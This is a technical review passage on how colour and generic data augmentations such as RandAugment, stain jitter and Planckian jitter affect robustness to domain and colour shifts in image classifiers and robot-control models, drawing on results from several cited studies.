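In the same study, models trained with the full 3-Augment policy were about as accurate on ordinary colour pictures as those trained with RandAugment. A ResNet-50 scored 79.4% with 3-Augment and 79.5% with RandAugment. A medium-sized vision transformer scored 83.1% with 3-Augment and 82.7% with RandAugment, and a large one scored 84.2% and 84.0%. These scores don't measure whether training on grey pictures helps a model classify recoloured ones.

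Testing these pairs of networks on grey and hue-rotated pictures would take little compute, since they are already trained. If the resemblance principle holds, 3-Augment should have a clear advantage in grey and a smaller one, if any, on wrong hues. Measuring what RandAugment contributes would take new training runs: one without it, one with all its operations and one with only the geometric ones, each repeated several times. Comparing accuracy in colour, in grey and at each angle of hue rotation would show whether the colour operations help.

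## Does RandAugment narrow the gap between real domains?

RandAugment usually makes a classifier more accurate on pictures from a new hospital or camera. It also improves accuracy on pictures from familiar sources, so the gap between new and familiar sources shrinks by less than the gain on new ones. On tissue slides, randomly changing the dye colours narrows the gap much more. RandAugment's measured benefit varies between studies of the same datasets, and in some comparisons RandAugment lowers accuracy.

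### Stained tissue and wildlife cameras

Pathologists usually dye tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. Hospitals differ in their dyes, procedures and scanners, so similar tissue can look more purple at one hospital and pinker at another. In Camelyon17, a network is trained to detect tumours in small patches of tissue slides from three hospitals, then tested on patches from a different hospital.

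Tumour and healthy patches are equally common at every hospital, so recognising the hospital doesn't by itself help a network classify a patch. But colour can help. When Gao and colleagues plotted the colours of tumour and healthy patches from the training hospitals, the averages differed enough for a network to separate the two with a simple threshold. A threshold that works at one hospital may fail at another whose patches are a different shade of purple.

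iWildCam contains pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that passing animals set off. The network has to name the species, or report that the picture is empty. It trains on pictures from 243 cameras and is then tested on others. Camera traps typically take colour pictures by day and grey ones at night, when they rely on infrared light. But a move to a new camera is not a move from colour to grey, because the same camera can take both kinds. The vegetation, the viewing angle and the local animals change as well, so the iWildCam gap reflects many differences, of which colour is only one.

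Empty pictures make up 37% of iWildCam's training set, and a network could reach a fair accuracy by recognising those and a few common species. Gao and colleagues therefore use a score called macro F1. For each species,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the network's "zebra" answers that are right, and recall is the share of zebra pictures that it finds. Macro F1 is the average over all species, so a rare antelope counts as much as a common one.

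### New hospitals and new cameras

For Camelyon17, Gao and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 convolutional network from scratch and averaged 20 runs. For iWildCam, they started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and averaged five runs. The table shows some of their results and the gaps calculated from them.

| Dataset and score | Training method | Familiar domains | New domains | Domain gap |
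|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | No augmentation | 89.3% | 65.2% | 24.1 points |
| | RandAugment | 94.9% | 75.3% | 19.6 points |
| | Mixup | 86.9% | 69.4% | 17.5 points |
| | Stain colour jitter | 96.7% | 90.5% | 6.2 points |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | No augmentation | 46.5% | 30.2% | 16.3 points |
| | RandAugment | 48.9% | 33.3% | 15.6 points |
| | Cutout | 47.9% | 32.6% | 15.3 points |
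| | IRM | 39.4% | 27.8% | 11.6 points |
| | Copy-paste | 50.2% | 36.5% | 13.7 points |

IRM is a training method designed to find cues that have the same relation to the label in every domain. Copy-paste cuts the animal out of a picture and pastes it onto an empty background from another picture.

On Camelyon17, RandAugment raised accuracy by 5.6 points at the familiar hospitals and by 10.1 points at the new one, which narrowed the gap by 4.5 points. More than half of the gain at the new hospital therefore also appeared at the familiar ones. The 10.1-point gain is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The narrowing of the gap is less certain, because its standard error is about 3.8 points if the four averages are independent.

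On iWildCam, RandAugment raised scores at both familiar and new cameras by two to three points, so the gap between them barely changed. Cutout did almost as well, although it only blanks out a square and leaves the other colours unchanged. This suggests that RandAugment's colour operations contributed little there. Gao and colleagues also compared the results with a trend line that predicts a model's score at new cameras from its score at familiar ones. The generic augmentations moved models along the line, while copy-paste moved them above it, an improvement that Taori and colleagues call effective robustness. IRM and similar methods also added effective robustness, but most of them scored lower at new cameras than plain training without augmentation.

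On iWildCam, IRM had the smallest gap in the table but also the lowest score at new cameras. On Camelyon17, Mixup had a smaller gap than RandAugment but was 5.9 points less accurate at the new hospital.

Stain colour jitter works on the dyes instead of on red, green and blue. Dyes absorb light, and the logarithm of a pixel's values turns their combined absorption into a sum. A fixed matrix M describes how strongly each dye absorbs red, green and blue. For a pixel x, the program first estimates the amounts of dye,

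S = −log(x) M⁻¹

and then changes them slightly and converts them back into a colour:

new x = exp[−(αS + β)M]

It draws α at random between 1 − σ and 1 + σ, and β between −σ and σ. Gao and colleagues tried strengths σ from 0.05 to 0.1, so α never changed the amount of dye by more than a tenth. These small changes raised accuracy at the new hospital by 25.3 points. RandAugment makes much larger changes to colour, but few of them resemble those caused by a different batch of dye.

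An engineer could also adapt RandAugment to stained tissue by adding stain jitter to its list of operations, with M setting σ, and removing Invert and Solarize, which produce colours that no stained slide has. The search for N and M would work as before. This policy would keep RandAugment's variety, but writing it would require knowledge of the dyes.

A stronger starting model can matter more than either augmentation. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a large version of CLIP on Camelyon17. Without augmentation, it was 99.5% accurate at the hospitals it was trained on and 96.0% at the new one, a gap of 3.5 points. Stain jitter reduced the gap to 2.3 points. On iWildCam, CLIP's gap was 12.1 points without augmentation and 11.1 with copy-paste. They did not try RandAugment with CLIP, but it would have had little room to improve the Camelyon17 results.

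### The argument for targeted augmentation

Gao and colleagues call stain jitter and copy-paste targeted augmentations. Their case for them rests on four premises.

1. Some of the features that differ between domains are useful everywhere, and others are misleading. A savanna background makes an elephant more likely at any camera, while the exact number of trees in view says nothing about the species.
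2. With few training domains, misleading features line up with the labels by chance. More pictures from the same three hospitals don't help, because they repeat the same coincidence.
3. Generic augmentations, such as mirror flips, vary features that have little to do with the domain, so they leave the coincidence in place.
4. An augmentation that randomises everything that differs between domains also destroys the useful features.

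It follows that the best augmentation randomises the misleading features and leaves the useful ones alone.

Gao and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression with unlimited pictures from each domain. Let D be the number of training domains and p the number of features that vary with the domain. Excess error is the average error on new domains, minus that of the best possible linear model. Let C be the excess error of a model that ignores every feature that varies with the domain. Then:

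- With no augmentation, or only generic augmentation, the expected excess error is at least C × (1 − D/p) when D is smaller than p.
- With everything that varies between domains randomised, it is exactly C, however many domains there are.
- With targeted augmentation and enough domains, it falls towards zero roughly as (log D)/D.

In the simulations, 505 features vary with the domain and only five of them are useful. The variance between domains is ten times the variance within a domain. With 200 training domains, the formulas give an excess error of at least 0.60 C without augmentation and at most about 0.07 C with targeted augmentation.

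The theorem illustrates the idea but only partly explains the Camelyon17 result. Its guarantee for targeted augmentation requires many more than three domains, even if only one varying feature is useful. It also implies that generic augmentation has no benefit, yet RandAugment helped on both datasets. Gao and colleagues explain that generic augmentation can keep a model from memorising individual examples, which reduced the error on new domains in a simulation with only 5,000 examples. RandAugment is also probably not purely generic, because its colour operations alter the stain, though crudely.

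One test moderately supported the fourth premise. Copy-paste normally uses backgrounds only from cameras that have recorded the same species, which roughly preserves the habitat. When Gao and colleagues allowed any background, the score at new cameras fell from 36.5% to 34.7%. This was still well above the 30.2% without augmentation, so most of the gain came from changing the background, not from matching the habitat. Allowing any background also gave a smaller gap between familiar and new cameras (12.4 points against 13.7), although scores were lower at both.

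Designing an augmentation around a misleading difference requires knowing that difference in advance. Pathologists know that stains vary, and biologists know that habitat matters, but in a new field there may be no such knowledge. RandAugment doesn't require it, which is the main argument for using it. A reasonable guess about the difference can also fall short. In a third dataset, Gao and colleagues turned recordings of bird calls into pictures and jittered their colours to imitate different microphone settings. This alone scored 26.1% on new microphones, against 27.8% without augmentation. The score rose to 37.8% only when they also pasted the calls onto other recordings from the same region.

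### Learning the difference from pictures

A program can sometimes learn the difference between domains by itself. In *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021) trained an image generator on pictures from the training hospitals in Camelyon17. It learned to separate a picture's content from its style, and could then redraw the same cells in a new style. The redrawn pictures differed mainly in colour and brightness.

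They did not use the redrawn pictures as ordinary training examples. Their method compares the classifier's predictions for a picture and its redrawn copy, and minimises

classification error + λ × difference between the two predictions

The weight λ rises whenever the difference exceeds a set margin and falls otherwise. Accuracy at the new hospital reached 94.8%, compared with 73.3% for plain training.

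The fourth premise seems to imply a worse result, since the method discourages the classifier from using anything that the generator varies. The result was probably better because the generator varied the stain and left the cells alone, which made the method targeted even though nobody had specified the target. However, the generator can only learn variation that is present in the training hospitals' images. On satellite pictures, the same method raised accuracy on new domains only from 51.3% to 52.3%.

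Another option is to learn from unlabelled pictures of the new domain. *MaskMedPaint* (Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi, 2024) trains an image generator on the labelled pictures and then on backgrounds from the new domain, and uses it to repaint everything outside the object in the training pictures. In one test on skin lesions, rulers appeared mostly beside melanomas in the training pictures, but not in the new domain. The method raised accuracy in the new domain from 14.6% to 34.4%, but lowered it in the familiar domain from 93.0% to 74.6%. The gap almost halved, from 78.4 points to 40.2, but nearly half of that narrowing came from the lower accuracy in the familiar domain. A simpler method, which hid everything except the lesion, reached 38.5% in the new domain.

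Jin and colleagues report that repainting also improved results on a version of iWildCam. The method repaints only the animal's surroundings, so this result doesn't show how a change between grey and colour in the animals themselves affects a network. A zebra photographed at night would stay grey in front of a daytime savanna. The paper's listed comparisons include Mixup and CutMix but not RandAugment. A direct test would train two networks on night pictures only, one with RandAugment and one without, and compare their scores on day pictures from the same cameras.

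### Colour operations and geometric operations

Robey and colleagues ran an experiment that should help show whether RandAugment's colour or geometric operations matter for tissue slides. They replaced their image generator with standard augmentations and kept the rest of the method. They tried full RandAugment, a colour version with ten operations, including Equalize, Invert, Solarize and Color, and a geometric version with rotation, a vertical slant, shifts in both directions and Cutout. They also tried PIL's Color operation alone, which they called colour jitter, and brightness combined with contrast.

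The paper plots the accuracies without listing them. It says that all five augmentations did well and that the learned generator did best, but it doesn't compare the colour half with the geometric half. The experiment also tested the augmentations as part of a method that penalises changed predictions, which can affect accuracy a great deal. On Coloured MNIST's reversed test set, plain training scored 10.0%. Using the generator's pictures as ordinary augmentation raised this to 22.5%, while the full method reached 63.5%. A good result for RandAugment inside the method is therefore weak evidence that it works well as ordinary augmentation.

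*Simple, Safe, and Overlooked* (Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer comparison on Camelyon17, using ordinary augmentation and the same type of network each time.

| Training method | Main change | Accuracy at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | None | 63% |
| Random flips | Geometry | 69% |
| Random crops | Geometry | 70% |
| Grayscale | Colour | 74% |
| RandAugment | Both | 82% |
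| Colour jitter | Colour | 94% |

Varying colour matters most on this dataset. Colour jitter gained 31 points, while the geometric augmentations, flips and crops, gained six or seven. Each figure averages only three runs, but a difference this large is hard to explain by chance. However, flips and crops are not RandAugment's own geometric operations.

RandAugment probably does less to narrow the gap than colour jitter because it varies colour less consistently. With N = 2 and the published list, it draws Brightness, Contrast or Color for only 38% of pictures. Colour jitter usually changes all three properties together, in most or all pictures. Wiles and colleagues found that the Color operation alone lowered performance on Camelyon17, possibly because it changes only saturation, while stains also differ in hue and darkness.

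Yoo and Yoon measured a gain in average accuracy on PACS, whose domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but they tested the whole RandAugment policy, so the gain can't be divided between colour and geometry. Robey and colleagues' learned generator raised the average by 2.6 points over plain training, almost entirely because accuracy on sketches rose from 74.8% to 85.2%. Accuracy on paintings fell from 83.2% to 80.6%. The improvement on sketches could have come from learning to do without colour, texture or shading, since sketches lack all three and the generator could have varied any of them.

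### Colour matching on other medical pictures

The main purpose of the study by Doerrich and colleagues was to test a simple augmentation that they call Colorist. It gives one training picture the overall colours of another. For each of the three colour channels, it computes

new value = (old value − mean of this picture) × (spread of the other picture ÷ spread of this picture) + mean of the other picture

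where the spread is the standard deviation. Suppose a pixel has a red value of 180 in a picture whose red values have a mean of 160 and a spread of 20. If the other picture has a mean of 200 and a spread of 10, the new value is 20 × 0.5 + 200 = 210. The cells keep their shapes and positions, and nobody has to describe the dyes. The program applies this to 30% of the training pictures.

The researchers tested RandAugment on seven domain shifts in medical images. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each category) on the new domain.

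| Shift | Guessing | No augmentation | RandAugment | Colour jitter | Colour matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 50% | 63% | 82% | 94% | 93% |
| Tissue with a different stain and organ | 50% | 61% | 63% | 71% | 87% |
| Blood cells, new laboratory | 8% | 31% | 54% | 50% | 44% |
| Bone marrow cells to blood cells | 8% | 16% | 51% | 36% | 46% |
| Skin conditions, darker skin (Fitzpatrick17k) | 33% | 36% | 40% | 39% | 40% |
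| Skin conditions, darker skin (DDI) | 50% | 48% | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| Retinas, new camera | 20% | 22% | 22% | 19% | 21% |

We can learn little about augmentation from the last three rows, because no method did much better than guessing. In the other four, the best method depends on the shift. Colour jitter and colour matching were clearly better than RandAugment on Camelyon17, while RandAugment was better than both on the two sets of cells.

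The cell pictures come from different microscopes and preparation methods, so they may differ in sharpness and scale as well as colour. Doerrich and colleagues acknowledge that colour matching does not correct differences in resolution or geometry. RandAugment varies sharpness, contrast and shape, which may be why it did better on these pictures. Because it doesn't target any particular difference, it is at a disadvantage when one known difference dominates, but it can help when several unknown ones occur together.

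Colour matching has the best average in the study, 54% over the seven shifts compared with 52% for RandAugment, but its lead over RandAugment depends on one dataset. The training pictures in that dataset show breast tissue stained with the usual purple and pink dyes, and the test pictures show bowel tissue with another kind of stain. Without this dataset, the averages are 49% for colour matching and 50% for RandAugment. Colour matching takes its colours only from the training pictures, so it cannot have imitated the new stain. Perhaps it helped by weakening the link between a picture's overall colour and its label.

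Doerrich and colleagues report scores only for the new domains in these seven tests, so the results show where accuracy rose but not whether the domain gap narrowed.

### Why results for the same dataset disagree

RandAugment looks less useful in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025). Most of the paper's tests combine several artificial shifts. For example, an object's shape might match its colour in 99% of training pictures and one background colour might never appear, while all combinations are equally common in the test pictures. For networks trained from scratch, RandAugment raised average accuracy across five datasets from 62.4% to 71.5%. The hardest shift was a misleading link between a cue and the label, and adding other shifts to it made little further difference.

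The results on real domains were mixed. Jeon and colleagues state that they used a ResNet-18 for every method, but the memory use they list for RandAugment is the same as for a ResNet-50 and more than three times that of a ResNet-18. The table therefore includes scores for both networks without augmentation. All scores are accuracies on new domains.

| Dataset | Starting point | ResNet-18, no augmentation | ResNet-50, no augmentation | RandAugment |
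|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | From scratch | 82.8% | 75.9% | 77.2% |
| Camelyon17 | Pretrained | 84.4% | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| iWildCam | From scratch | 51.8% | 53.4% | 47.5% |
| iWildCam | Pretrained | 59.5% | 66.8% | 65.1% |

On Camelyon17 from scratch, RandAugment either lost 5.6 points or gained 1.4, depending on which network is the right comparison. With pretraining, it helped compared with either network. On iWildCam, it hurt compared with either network when training from scratch, but with pretraining, whether it helped again depends on the comparison network.

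The Camelyon17 results disagree partly in their baselines. Without augmentation, accuracy at the new hospital was 63% for Doerrich and colleagues, 65.2% for Gao and colleagues, 70.3% for Koh and colleagues, and between 75.9% and 82.8% for the two networks that Jeon and colleagues trained from scratch. This range of almost 20 points is wider than most of the effects under study. Among networks trained from scratch, RandAugment also helped less where accuracy without augmentation was already high.

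Some of the range is due to chance. Robey and colleagues list 73.3% for plain training, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points across runs. Gao and colleagues found that the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also changed how methods compared at familiar and new hospitals, so they fixed it for all methods. Their estimate of what RandAugment does on Camelyon17 is the most reliable, because they ran each method 20 times and reported scores for both familiar and new hospitals.

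The iWildCam studies used different scores. Jeon and colleagues used plain accuracy, which depends mostly on empty pictures and common species, while macro F1 gives rare species equal weight. RandAugment could therefore improve the recognition of rare animals and still lower overall accuracy. Training length may also matter, because Jeon and colleagues stopped after at most 10,000 steps of 128 pictures, or about ten passes through the training set, and a network trained from scratch on heavily altered pictures may need longer. They also used N = 2 and M = 9 on the real datasets, while Gao and colleagues tuned N and the share of pictures that RandAugment altered. Running both setups with both scores would show which of these differences matters.

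## When robustness comes from ignoring colour

A network can have a small colour gap for two reasons. It may use colour where it helps and rely on shape where colour is missing or wrong, or it may have stopped using colour altogether. Testing on grey and recoloured pictures of buses can't distinguish these two networks, because both still recognise the bus.

A task that needs colour can distinguish a network that copes without colour from one that ignores it. Suppose both have to sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, and the tomatoes differ only in colour: the ripe ones are red and the unripe ones an equally bright green. In colour, the network that copes gets nearly all of them right, while the one that ignores colour does no better than chance. In grey, both have to guess. The better network therefore has a colour gap of almost 50 points on this task, while the other has no gap.

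### A robot that picks up the wrong ball

The clearest demonstration comes from robot control. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) studied models that turn camera pictures and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They trained one such model, SmolVLA, on simulated tasks, once without augmentation and once with very wide colour jitter. The jitter rotated hue by up to 180° in either direction, multiplied saturation by 0 to 4 and brightness by 0.2 to 3, and changed contrast and sharpness more mildly. They then tested both versions on colour and grey pictures.

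| Task suite | Training | Success in colour | Success in grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | No augmentation | 81.2% | 0.0% |
| | Wide colour jitter | 79.4% | 80.1% |
| LIBERO-Object | No augmentation | 89.4% | 10.0% |
| | Wide colour jitter | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| LIBERO-10 | No augmentation | 58.4% | 0.0% |
| | Wide colour jitter | 50.2% | 47.8% |

On the first suite, the jitter removed a gap of 81.2 points and lowered performance in colour by only 1.8 points. Without augmentation, performance dropped much more than it does for classifiers on everyday objects, perhaps because a robot acts on one picture after another and its errors add up.

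These tasks seldom require a robot to use colour to choose between objects of the same shape, so Watanabe and colleagues set up a real arm with a red ball and a blue ball and told it which one to pick up. They tested each version of the model 80 times. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Training | Success | Failed by taking the wrong ball | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
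| No augmentation | 63 (78.8%) | 2 | 15 |
| Wide jitter, including hue | 39 (48.8%) | 37 | 4 |
| Wide jitter, hue unchanged | 76 (95.0%) | 0 | 4 |

With the full jitter, the arm became better at handling the balls, since failures other than taking the wrong ball fell from 15 to 4. But it took the right ball 39 times and the wrong one 37 times, about what chance would give. During training, the jitter could give the "red" ball in a demonstration any hue. A model could still have used the difference between the two balls' hues, which a hue rotation preserves, but this one evidently didn't learn to.

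Watanabe and colleagues say the jitter degrades the model's visual encoder, the part that turns pictures into numbers. But they froze the encoder's weights during training, so the loss must have arisen in the later parts of the model, which learned to disregard whatever colour information the encoder still supplied.

This experiment used colour jitter far wider than usual (the software's default hue range is only ±18°), not RandAugment. RandAugment seldom changes hue that much, so a network trained with it should keep much more of its ability to tell red from blue. The model also controlled a robot rather than classifying images, although choosing between two balls is much like classifying them.

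### What RandAugment costs some categories

For classifiers, the known harm from RandAugment is smaller and affects particular categories. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet with RandAugment at strengths from M = 1 to M = 9. The highest strength raised average accuracy by about 0.5% but lowered accuracy by about 4% in a minority of categories. They report that RandAugment and colour jitter often increase confusion between categories that differ in colour or texture.

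They attribute this to augmentation making pictures of one category look like those of another. If a program recolours some pictures of ripe tomatoes green and keeps the label "ripe", the network learns to call green tomatoes ripe. It then becomes less accurate on unripe tomatoes, even if the program never altered a picture of one.

The 4% figure probably overstates the harm. Each category has only 50 validation pictures, so 4% is two pictures, and some of the worst-affected categories will have ranked there by chance. The labels probably inflate the figure too. When Kirichenko and colleagues studied random cropping, the 50 worst-affected categories lost 5% accuracy by the original labels but only 1% by corrected labels that accept more than one answer. Many of the apparent errors were choices between near-duplicate categories.

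The experiment may understate the harm RandAugment does, because it compared strong RandAugment with weak RandAugment rather than with no RandAugment. Equalize is equally strong at every M, so any harm it causes would not show up in the comparison.

The tomato example also suggests weakening the augmentation of ripe tomatoes rather than unripe ones. Kirichenko and colleagues tried the equivalent for cropping, weakening it for the 50 categories that had begun to appear most often as wrong answers. Accuracy in the harmed categories rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, while the overall average fell from 76.8% to 76.7%. An earlier approach removed augmentation from the harmed categories themselves and reduced their accuracy to 43.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues' method avoids weakening augmentation for the whole dataset, but it requires training several networks first to find out which categories appear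 as wrong answers.

### Features that lose colour before anyone needs it

Many networks learn general-purpose features before anyone decides what to use them for. A common method of self-supervised learning, which needs no labels, trains the network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of each picture. If the copies differ in colour, the network can easily make its outputs agree by discarding colour.

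In *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained networks with colour jitter of different strengths and estimated how much colour information the features retained. Stronger jitter left less of it, and classifiers built on those features were worse at recognising flowers and food.

Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) found in *Planckian Jitter* that the harm depends on the task. They trained networks without labels on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories, then froze the features and trained a simple classifier on them to recognise either the CIFAR-100 categories or 102 kinds of flower. Every picture was 32 pixels square.

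| Colour augmentation | CIFAR-100 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 36.5% |
| Colour jitter and random grayscale | 59.9% | 30.0% |
| Colour jitter only | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| Jitter limited to plausible lighting | 47.3% | 42.8% |

The usual recipe, which combines jitter with random grayscale, gained 18 points on CIFAR-100 but lost 6.5 on flowers. Both effects almost vanished without the grey pictures, so grayscale caused most of the gain and most of the loss in this experiment. This matters when choosing an augmentation policy, because 3-Augment includes many grey pictures while standard RandAugment includes none. The comparison may not carry over fully to training with labels, which favours keeping colour information wherever it predicts the label.

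The results for flowers reversed with larger pictures. When Zini and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet at 224 pixels square, the usual recipe scored 93.2% on flowers, against 90.3% for jitter limited to plausible lighting. They suggest that shape and texture are informative enough at this resolution for colour to add little. On 200 species of bird, the usual recipe still did worse, at 54.5% against 56.3%.

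### How much colour a foundation model keeps

*Enhancing color selectivity in foundation models for downstream color vision tasks* (Bianco, 2025) compared two groups of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models used as the starting point for many tasks. One was the DINOv2 family, trained without labels, and the other was a set of vision transformers trained on labels or hashtags. Each model stayed frozen, and only a single layer added on top was trained for each task. DINOv2 models averaged 45.4% at sorting vehicles into 15 colours, and the other transformers averaged 77.0%. On the skin colour of cartoon faces, the averages were 38.1% and 66.4%.

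Bianco also counted colour-selective neurons, whose response to the coloured pictures that activate them most falls to less than a quarter of its original strength when those pictures are made grey. They made up about 10% of the outputs in DINOv2 and 26% in the other transformers. Bianco links this difference to the difference in accuracy, but the link is loose. Only 1.4% of the neurons in a ResNet-18 were colour-selective, yet its 54.6% accuracy in classifying vehicle colours was higher than that of any DINOv2 model.

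DINOv2 still keeps some colour information. It was much better than the other transformers at marking which parts of a picture show skin, a task that uses separate features for each patch instead of one summary of the picture. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) also used patch features, averaged over the picture. It trained a simple classifier to name an object's typical colour out of ten, then tested it on kinds of object that weren't in the training data. With DINOv2, the classifier named the right colour for 71% to 81% of these, and larger models did better. Colour may simply be harder to extract from the summary feature than from the patch features.

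The same experiment also shows why colour tests in general call for caution. When Chen and colleagues turned the pictures grey, the classifier still named the right colour for 46% to 52% of the objects, whereas always naming the most common colour would have scored 14%. Features that identify an object, or its material, evidently help predict its usual colour. A model can therefore answer "yellow" for a banana without using any colour in the picture. A good test needs objects that are equally likely to have either colour, like the two balls.

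Bianco's remedy for DINOv2 needs no further training. It replaces the output of each neuron that hardly responds to colour with the square root of its magnitude, keeping the sign, and leaves the other neurons unchanged. Average accuracy on vehicle colours rose from 45.4% to 58.6%. The reason for this improvement is not obvious. The outputs are smaller than 1, so taking the square root enlarges them (0.04 becomes 0.2), and these are the outputs that carry the least colour information. Perhaps the change puts the features on a scale that suits the final layer better. It can't add information, so the colour information must already have been in the features.

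Results on finer colour differences point the other way from Bianco's, but they are hard to interpret. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) tested about 50 models on 18 reference colours, each surrounded by 500 others. People can't distinguish 250 of those 500 from the reference, and the study measured how much these overlap with the 250 that a model treats as most similar to it. Self-supervised models generally did best, but even the best overlap was only about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing 250 colours at random would give about 0.33, since about 125 colours would be in both sets and 375 in at least one. Either every model did worse than chance or the published description of the measure is incomplete.

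### Leaving hue alone

The simplest way to keep colour is to stop changing hue, the part that identifies objects. Lighting and exposure often change how bright and vivid a ball looks, but seldom turn a red ball blue. Watanabe and colleagues therefore dropped the hue rotation and kept the wide changes in saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. This setup produced the 95.0% in the table above.

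They also tried five variants that left hue unchanged but narrowed the other changes or dropped one of them. In normal lighting, the arm never took the wrong ball in 40 trials with each variant. Its success rate still ranged from 67.5% to 97.5%, so the other changes affected how well the arm moved but not which ball it chose.

A harder test used red and pink objects, which have similar hues and differ mainly in saturation and brightness. The model trained with wide changes of saturation but no change of hue chose the wrong object in only 3 of 40 trials, compared with 13 for the model trained without augmentation and 15 for the one trained with full jitter. The saturation changes probably didn't blur the distinction because jitter alters the whole picture at once, so the pink object usually remains paler than the red one.

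This remedy can't restore an ability a model lacks. A second robot model, π0.5, took the right ball 38 times and the wrong one 35 times without any augmentation. With hue-preserving augmentation, the counts were 41 and 39. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that the model's earlier training is the cause.

RandAugment could follow the same principle by dropping Invert, Solarize, Posterize, Equalize and AutoContrast. The remaining operations would be Brightness, Contrast, Color, Sharpness and the geometric ones, none of which changes hue much. The classifier would then be less protected against wrong hues and tints.

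### Simulating plausible light

Planckian jitter, the method of Zini and colleagues, does change hues, but only in ways that a change of lighting could. It treats the light source as an ideal glowing body, whose colour depends only on its temperature T. Planck's law gives the energy at each wavelength λ:

energy = 2πhc² ÷ [λ⁵ × (e^(hc/λkT) − 1)]

where h, c and k are physical constants. The program draws T at random between 3,000 kelvin, an orange light like that of a household bulb, and 15,000 kelvin, which is bluish. It converts the light into an amount of red, green and blue, and multiplies every pixel by these three numbers. Finally, it changes brightness and contrast. A ripe tomato may become more orange or more purple, but an unripe one in the same picture shifts with it, and the two remain distinct.

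Features from this training gave almost constant accuracy on vegetables, fruit and birds under simulated lights from 4,000 to 14,000 kelvin. With the usual jitter, accuracy fell as the light moved away from white. The test partly used the same changes the network had trained on. Results with real cameras may differ, since tinting a finished picture doesn't reproduce their white balance errors.

Zini and colleagues acknowledge that their features describe shape and texture less well, since a network that can match two copies by colour relies less on either. To address this, they train two networks, one with each kind of jitter, and join their features, which doubles the computation needed for training. On birds this raised accuracy to 60.7%, compared with 56.2% for joining two networks both trained with the usual jitter. So most of the gain came from combining different features, not just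 from having more of them.

Simulating plausible lighting is also the wrong approach for some colour shifts. Tissue stains don't vary from orange to blue as lighting does, so stain colour jitter models the dyes instead.

### Predicting what the augmentation did

Lee and colleagues keep the strong jitter but give the network a second task. It receives two altered copies of a picture and has to predict how their alterations differ. If the program set saturation to 0.8 on one copy and 0.3 on the other, the correct answer is 0.5. The network can't work this out from features that contain no colour, so training pushes it to keep some. The total loss is

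usual loss + λ × error in the predicted differences

where λ sets the importance of the second task. The same approach could work with RandAugment if the network had to predict which operations the program had drawn.

The method raised one small self-supervised network's accuracy on flowers from 59.2% to 72.2%. A larger one that had trained on more categories improved from 88.1% to 90.7%. The method also helped a network trained with labels, by about two points on flowers and from 63.7% to 65.3% on birds, where it had five species to choose from and five examples of each.

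Colour accounts for an unknown share of these gains, because the networks also had to predict how the program had cropped each copy. The method does not make a classifier robust to colour shifts. It keeps colour information available, so the final classifier may still rely on it too much.

### Networks that share shapes across colours

The remaining remedy changes the network instead of the images. A colour-invariant network gives the same output whatever the hue of the input. In a colour-equivariant network, changing the hue rearranges the internal features in a predictable way, so the network can recognise the same shape in a new colour and still retain information about that colour.

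*Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) builds colour equivariance from ordinary filters. The network applies each filter in three versions, with hues 120° apart, and stores the three responses side by side. A filter that has learned to detect red petals then also detects green and blue ones. Rotating the picture's hue by 120° changes the order of the three responses but not their values.

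One test of colour equivariance used handwritten digits in red, green or blue. The network had to name both the digit and its colour, which made 30 categories, and some combinations were rare in training. The equivariant network scored 91.4% and an ordinary one 71.6%. A network trained on grey digits scored 24.2% and a colour-invariant one 29.4%. Recognising every digit and guessing its colour would give 33.3%, so these two failed mainly because they couldn't tell the colours apart.

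The results on real photographs are less clear-cut. The hue-shifted columns show average accuracy over rotations from −180° to 180°.

| Network | Flowers, original | Flowers, hue-shifted | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, hue-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 66.8% | 13.4% | 69.7% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary, with colour jitter | 68.8% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 67.1% |
| Equivariant | 68.2% | 33.3% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
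| Equivariant, with colour jitter | 74.2% | 73.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Equivariant in early layers only, with jitter | 71.7% | 71.4% | 69.4% | 68.7% |
| Colour-invariant layer, with jitter | 75.1% | 75.7% | 66.0% | 65.0% |

Without jitter, the equivariant network recognised flowers well only near the three hue angles built into it. Jitter made it about equally accurate at every angle, so it can't then have depended on the absolute hue of the petals. It may have used the contrast between petals and leaves, which remains when all the hues rotate together. The network with a colour-invariant layer was slightly more accurate still on flowers, so these results don't show that a network has to keep colour to recognise them. On CIFAR-100, however, the colour-invariant network reached 42.3% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for the equivariant one.

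AugMix, which shares several operations with RandAugment, raised the ordinary network's accuracy on flowers to 75.5%, but the same network scored 16.0% on hue-shifted flowers. A varied augmentation policy can evidently improve accuracy on unshifted images a great deal while giving almost no protection against hue shifts.

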